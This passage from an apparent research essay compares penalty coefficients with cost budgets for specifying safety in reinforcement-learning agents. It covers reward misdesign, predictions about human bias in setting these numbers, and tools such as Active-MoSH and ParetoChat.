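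Some experts also fitted their rewards too closely to the learning algorithm they used, so the rewards worked less well with another one. A penalty found by trial and error may therefore depend on the algorithm as much as on the designer's values. If a robot behaves well with a collision penalty of 8 but not with 10, the designer will keep the 8, even if she thinks a collision is as bad as losing 10 points.

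In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and colleagues checked when published reward functions for self-driving cars would favour driving over staying parked. For example, if a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 points in a crash, driving scores higher as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. Even under the most cautious reward function they checked, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

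The designers surely wouldn't endorse that tradeoff for a real car. They may have chosen small penalties to help the agent learn, knowing that it would only drive in a simulator. Either way, the penalties in these papers are a poor guide to how much their designers care about crashes. Knox and colleagues found the problem by doing a short calculation, which a designer could do before training.

These studies don't show that designers would choose budgets any better than penalties. The default budget of 25 looks just as strange when someone works out what it permits. There seems to be no comparable survey of how people choose budgets.

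Designers could also judge an agent's behaviour without stating a number. Li and colleagues argue that safety requirements are often too complex to write down, and propose inferring them from people's answers. A person compares pairs of runs and labels each run safe or unsafe, and a model learns the cost function and the limit. In medical surveys, people tended to find choices easier than the alternatives, so this method might suit designers too.

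The robot experiments can't show whether it does, because a program that knew the true costs supplied the answers. Even with these error-free answers, agents trained with a standard preference model exceeded the true budgets in the three navigation tasks by 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues attribute this to occasional runs with very high costs. If the model learns which runs are unsafe but not how bad the worst ones are, it underestimates the average cost. Their own method kept the average within budget in all three tasks, but it relies on a setting that raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs. In the easiest task, which had a budget of 20, increasing this setting from 0 to 2 reduced the cost from 28 to 16.5 but also reduced the reward somewhat.

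They also ran a small language-model experiment with judgments from real people, who had compared answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness but had not chosen a penalty or a budget. None of the studies of designers had the same people set both a penalty and a budget for one agent, and no published study appears to have done so.

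## What does the evidence predict for people specifying safety for a learning agent?

We have no direct comparison among designers, so we have to extrapolate from shoppers, patients, students and planners. Their answers suggest six predictions, each of which an experiment could disprove. Errors should do less harm when an engineer can retrain the robot and check its behavior than when someone states a number once. Procedures that ask for both a weight and a threshold may catch some of these errors.

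### When the cost signal changes

If the scale of the cost signal changes, people will adjust the penalty coefficient too little. Suppose the delivery robot's program counts each collision as 1, and an engineer has set the coefficient at 10. A new simulator counts each collision as 0.2, so she should raise the coefficient to 50. If she stops at 25, each collision subtracts only 5 points from the robot's reward, and on the frontier $40\sqrt{c}$ the robot has 16 collisions per 1,000 deliveries instead of 4.

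This prediction rests on experiments by Fischer and by von Nitzsch and Weber, in which people adjusted an attribute's weight too little when its range changed. Going from ranges to units is a big step, because adjusting for a range takes judgment, while adjusting for a unit takes one multiplication. An engineer who knows about a change of units will probably get it right. The mistake is more likely when nobody announces the change, for example because a program rescales costs automatically. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt concluded that people have plausible ranges in mind when they weight attributes, and resist changing the weights when the reason seems trivial. Engineers may likewise have a plausible range of coefficients in mind and take it from one project to the next.

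To test this, researchers could show two groups the same robot but count a collision as 1 for one group and 0.2 for the other. If the second group's typical coefficient is five times the first's, the prediction is wrong. Even if the prediction is right, the error may be harmless in some tasks. In simulations of people's arm movements, *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that varying the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference, as long as the reward didn't include an effort penalty.

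Splitting one harm into several cost signals should raise its total weight. The classic experiment on splitting had 256 business students in Aachen evaluate a future job, according to a list of human studies in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025). But weights in decision analysis normally add up to 1, and penalty coefficients don't have to. If an engineer splits one collision signal into separate signals for people, pets and parked cars, and keeps the coefficient at 10 for each, the agent still loses 10 points per collision.

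The prediction should therefore hold mainly when one crash sets off several signals, such as contact, damage and a sudden stop. With a coefficient of 10 on each, the total penalty for a crash is 30 points, and the robot has 0.4 collisions instead of 4. The prediction fails if engineers who get three overlapping signals choose the same total penalty per crash as engineers who get one. Budgets may instead allow too many collisions, because someone who allows 4 each with people, pets and parked cars has allowed 12 in total.

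### How people will arrive at a budget

People will probably state a budget faster and more confidently than a penalty, because a budget is one number on one scale. This is the least certain of the six predictions. The students in Málaga who set levels finished quickly but found it hard work, and nobody in that experiment stated weights. Any advantage in confidence should be largest before people have seen a trained agent. The prediction is wrong if people given a penalty slider answer as quickly and feel as sure as people given a budget slider.

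Budgets will also follow defaults and the current agent's behavior, because people anchor on the numbers in front of them and often accept the risks they are used to. Researchers who build agents already set budgets this way. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that first trained an agent without limits to find out what costs were typical, then chose its budgets accordingly. The *CRAX* benchmark (2026) has an adjustable safety bound that researchers can use to make a task easier or harder.

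A company might not do the same with real collisions. The current agent's performance also gives information about the frontier, so it is sensible for people to respond to it. A fair test would show all participants the same complete frontier, then tell half of them that the current robot has 6 collisions and the other half that it has 12. If both groups choose similar budgets, the current robot's collision count had little effect beyond what it reveals about the frontier. I expect this prediction to carry over well, since a designer who has never thought about an acceptable number of collisions has little else to base a budget on.

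### What will change a budget

When people see how much reward they lose by keeping to a budget, many will revise it, even if they called it fixed. In the Spanish survey about olive groves, people stood by most of the choices that exceeded their stated maximum. A manager who insists on a limit of 1 collision for a robot might similarly relent when she learns that allowing a second would add 16.6 points.

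Applying a finding about taxes to injuries is a large extrapolation, and people with protected values may refuse to consider the tradeoff at all. The prediction should hold best for budgets that began as guesses and worst for limits set by a law or contract. Some people will also change an answer just because someone asks again, so a test needs a control group that gets a second chance to answer without seeing the lost reward. If that group revises its budgets as often as the group that sees the lost reward, then seeing it isn't what changes people's minds.

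The last prediction is that meaningful units will help people set budgets more than penalties. A designer can set a budget once the cost is measured in collisions, but to set a penalty of 10 points per collision, they must also know what a point is worth. Roy and colleagues recommend costs that equal 1 on each step where the agent does a certain thing and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps in which the agent does it, so a designer can specify that the agent should avoid forbidden ground 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues argue that this makes it unnecessary to train an agent without a budget first to find a sensible range for the budget.

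Their argument is plausible, but they tested agents, not the people who choose the numbers. Four groups would be enough to test the prediction. Half the participants would see the label "collisions" and the other half "cost", and within each half, some would set a penalty and the others a budget, in equal numbers. If the clearer label improves people's agreement on penalties as much as on budgets, the prediction is wrong. The predicted difference should also shrink if each reward point stands for a euro of profit.

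### Engineers who can look and people who answer once

An engineer who sets the penalty too low will see the robot hit things and can then raise the penalty. With one kind of harm, a few training runs may be enough to correct the first two errors. Adjusting penalties after watching the robot works less well when there are several kinds of harm. Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal while meeting up to three requirements, and tried seven penalty values for each requirement. With one requirement, many of the values worked. With two, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well, and with three, none of the 343 did. A grid with only seven values per penalty can miss good combinations, but few engineers would train even 343 agents.

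Even experts struggle to set weights when they can't train an agent between attempts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to land between two flags. The weights had to match the judgments of another person, who had watched pairs of video clips and picked the better attempt in each pair. After every change, the practitioners could see how many points each clip would earn. Six of them also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with those judgments.

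The practitioners changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. Agents trained with the final weights landed on the target in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the score, and in 20% otherwise. The 20% figure is an average over five people with a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is only possible if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The groups are too small to say how much the score helps, but the result shows that a practitioner can make dozens of adjustments and still end up with weights that don't work.

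It may help people to consider one situation at a time. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reports a user study in which people tuned rewards with sliders, either for several simulated environments at once or for each one separately. When people tuned a reward for each environment and a program combined their answers, they took less time and the resulting rewards led to better behavior.

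A regulator can't do any of this. A published limit may apply for years to robots that nobody has built yet, and revising it takes a public process. Damage from anchors and unclear units should therefore last longer. A budget in plain units, with a fixed review date, seems safer than a penalty coefficient because outsiders can check it more easily.

Patients also usually answer once, but they receive both the benefit and the harm, and a doctor can describe specific treatments. The threshold technique therefore suits them, as long as nobody applies the answer to a treatment with a smaller benefit. Pedestrians are worse off than either group, because usually nobody asks them for a number.

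### Asking for both numbers

A manager can begin with a provisional budget, look at what it costs and then revise it. She first writes down the budget and where it came from, so that she can later tell whether the results changed her mind. The engineers then train robots with that budget and with a few others on either side. On the frontier $40\sqrt{c}$, she would see:

| Budget (collisions) | Reward | Extra points per collision at the next budget |
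|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 56.6 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 113.1 | |

Suppose she started with 2 collisions and thinks avoiding one is worth about 10 points. Moving to 4 collisions earns 11.7 points for each extra one, so she accepts. Moving to 8 earns only 8.3 for each, so she stops at 4. If she still prefers 2 collisions after seeing this, either her estimate of 10 points was wrong or she cares about something the points leave out, and the analyst should ask which.

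The last column approximates the shadow price, and the estimate is less precise in real training. In the Button navigation task, Li and colleagues report a spread of about 12% of the average return across five training runs. A gain of a few percent from a slightly larger budget could easily be chance, so engineers need to repeat runs or compare widely spaced budgets.

Retraining an agent for every budget also takes a lot of computation. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) trained agents that take the budget as an input and adapt to a new task without changing their parameters. These agents take more risks when the budget is larger. A manager could try many budgets with one such agent, although how well it follows a new budget depends on its earlier training.

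Repeating the procedure in two districts can show whether the manager has a penalty or a limit in mind. Suppose the second district's frontier is $20\sqrt{c}$. If she picks 4 collisions in the first district and 1 in the second, she is giving up 10 points per collision avoided at the margin in both, so a penalty describes her preferences well. If she picks 4 in both, she has a limit in mind, and the engineers should use a budget.

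The display could also mislead her. She may settle for the middle row, or relax a sound limit because the screen shows the lost points but not the injured pedestrians. Showing the rows in a different order and describing a typical collision next to the reward would be easy precautions. If the limit comes from a law, the procedure can inform a request to change it, but she shouldn't revise it herself.

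### Active-MoSH

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, Active-MoSH, that works in a similar way. Users give each objective a soft bound, which they hope to reach, and a hard bound, which they say they won't break. The main example is brachytherapy, which treats cancer by placing a radiation source inside the body. A doctor might hope to cover more than 95% of a tumor but refuse to go below 90%, and hope to keep the bladder dose below 513 units but refuse to exceed 601.

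In each round, the program shows a few options and the user moves one bound. The program assumes that the options closest to the moved bound interest the user most, and uses that assumption to estimate how the user weighs the objectives. It also treats every stated bound, even a hard one, as an imprecise report of the user's true bound. A second component, C-MoSH, relaxes a bound slightly and checks whether another objective could improve. For the robot manager with a limit of 4 collisions, it might find the robot with 4.2 collisions that earns 100 points instead of 80.

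In the user study, 21 people recruited online picked computer-generated pictures for a magazine cover. They had to balance realism against vivid color to meet an assigned goal. Everyone used four methods: moving bounds, choosing between pairs, ranking all the options shown, and ranking some of them. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale and the average time per answer.

| | Moving bounds | Pairs | Full ranking | Partial ranking |
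|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 3.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Lets me express what I want | 4.25 | 3.20 | 2.58 | 3.58 |
| Trust | 4.50 | 3.83 | 3.50 | 4.00 |
| Seconds per answer | 9.7 | 2.8 | 11.5 | 16.7 |

By the second round, moving bounds had also shown people better options than pairs or full ranking had, though the difference from partial ranking was not statistically significant. The higher trust fits the prediction that people feel confident about thresholds, but the greater effort suggests that thresholds aren't easier than choices. Much of the confidence may come from C-MoSH. In a separate comparison, people stopped sooner after seeing a good option when the program included C-MoSH. Chen, Truong and colleagues take this as a sign of confidence, but acknowledge that tired people might stop sooner too.

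The participants were looking for a picture that fit someone else's goal, so the study doesn't show whether moving bounds helps people discover their own preferences. Some of the main results also use only the second session of people who took part twice, when the method was no longer new to them.

The radiotherapy test is closer to a real decision but even smaller. One expert planned treatments for three past patients, with six objectives and a limit of 30 minutes. The researchers scored each plan against the one that doctors had approved, with 1 meaning equally good on average. Plans made by moving bounds scored 1.11, and those made with the other three methods scored 0.80 to 0.82. For one patient, the expert found a plan with slightly better tumor coverage than the approved plan (96.0% versus 95.6%) and a lower dose to the bladder. When comparing pairs, the expert struggled to find a better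 plan than one that covered only 89% of the tumor, which is below the minimum in the researchers' example.

Doctors already think about doses in terms of limits, which may have favored the method. The score also weights all six objectives equally, so a different weighting could change the size of the advantage. Every comparison was with choices or rankings, so the experiments don't show whether stating bounds works better than stating weights.

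### ParetoChat

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a program from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com that doesn't require a person to state weights or thresholds. A language model converts a request such as "find a solution that balances both objectives" into weights, an order of priority, desired levels or bounds, and passes these to ordinary optimization software. It then presents the solution, explains how it interpreted the request and prompts the user for feedback.

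Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with the reference point method and NIMBUS, but no humans took part. Another language model played the decision maker. It could ask how good each solution was according to a hidden formula, but couldn't see the formula. The formula was either a weighted sum or one in which improvements matter less as an objective approaches its best value. Adding up the results for four types of problem gives:

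| | ParetoChat | NIMBUS | Reference point method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the best solution, weighted sum | 41 of 120 | 42 of 120 | 47 of 120 |
| Found the best solution, other formula | 29 of 120 | 38 of 120 | 56 of 120 |
| Solutions examined, average by problem type | 5 to 7 | 11 to 21 | 9 to 25 |

With ParetoChat, the decision maker had to look at far fewer solutions, but it was less reliable with the second formula. On the problems with three and four objectives and a weighted sum, ParetoChat found the best solution in 6 of 60 runs at first, and in 16 of 60 when Ceyhan told the simulated decision maker to continue for at least 15 rounds of conversation. A real manager might give up long before that. The only language model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, so newer models may do better.

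Ceyhan also used ParetoChat on past data from the company, assigning 449 orders to 284 couriers. When the user asked it to minimize delivery delay, ParetoChat gave delay a weight of 0.8, which led to a total delay of 288 minutes. The user then asked for the lowest achievable delay, and it used the same weights. When the user asked once more, it raised the weight to 0.9, and the delay fell to 285 minutes. The program treated delay as an absolute priority only when the user named the "lexicographic method", which puts one objective strictly before the others.

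The mistake here wasted three minutes, but the same misreading could matter more for safety. Someone who says "avoid collisions above all else" is refusing to trade collisions for anything, but an agent given a weight of 0.8 will still accept more collisions if it gains enough on other objectives. ParetoChat displays the weight, which helps only if the person understands what it means.

A request for balance is even more ambiguous. In the courier example, ParetoChat responded to one by giving every objective a weight of 1, which is reasonable when all the objectives are measured in minutes. For the delivery robot, equal weights on raw points and collisions would treat a collision as equal to losing 1 point and lead to 400 collisions per 1,000 deliveries. If the software first divides reward by its range of 160 points and collisions by their range of 16, the same request leads to 4 collisions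 per 1,000 deliveries.
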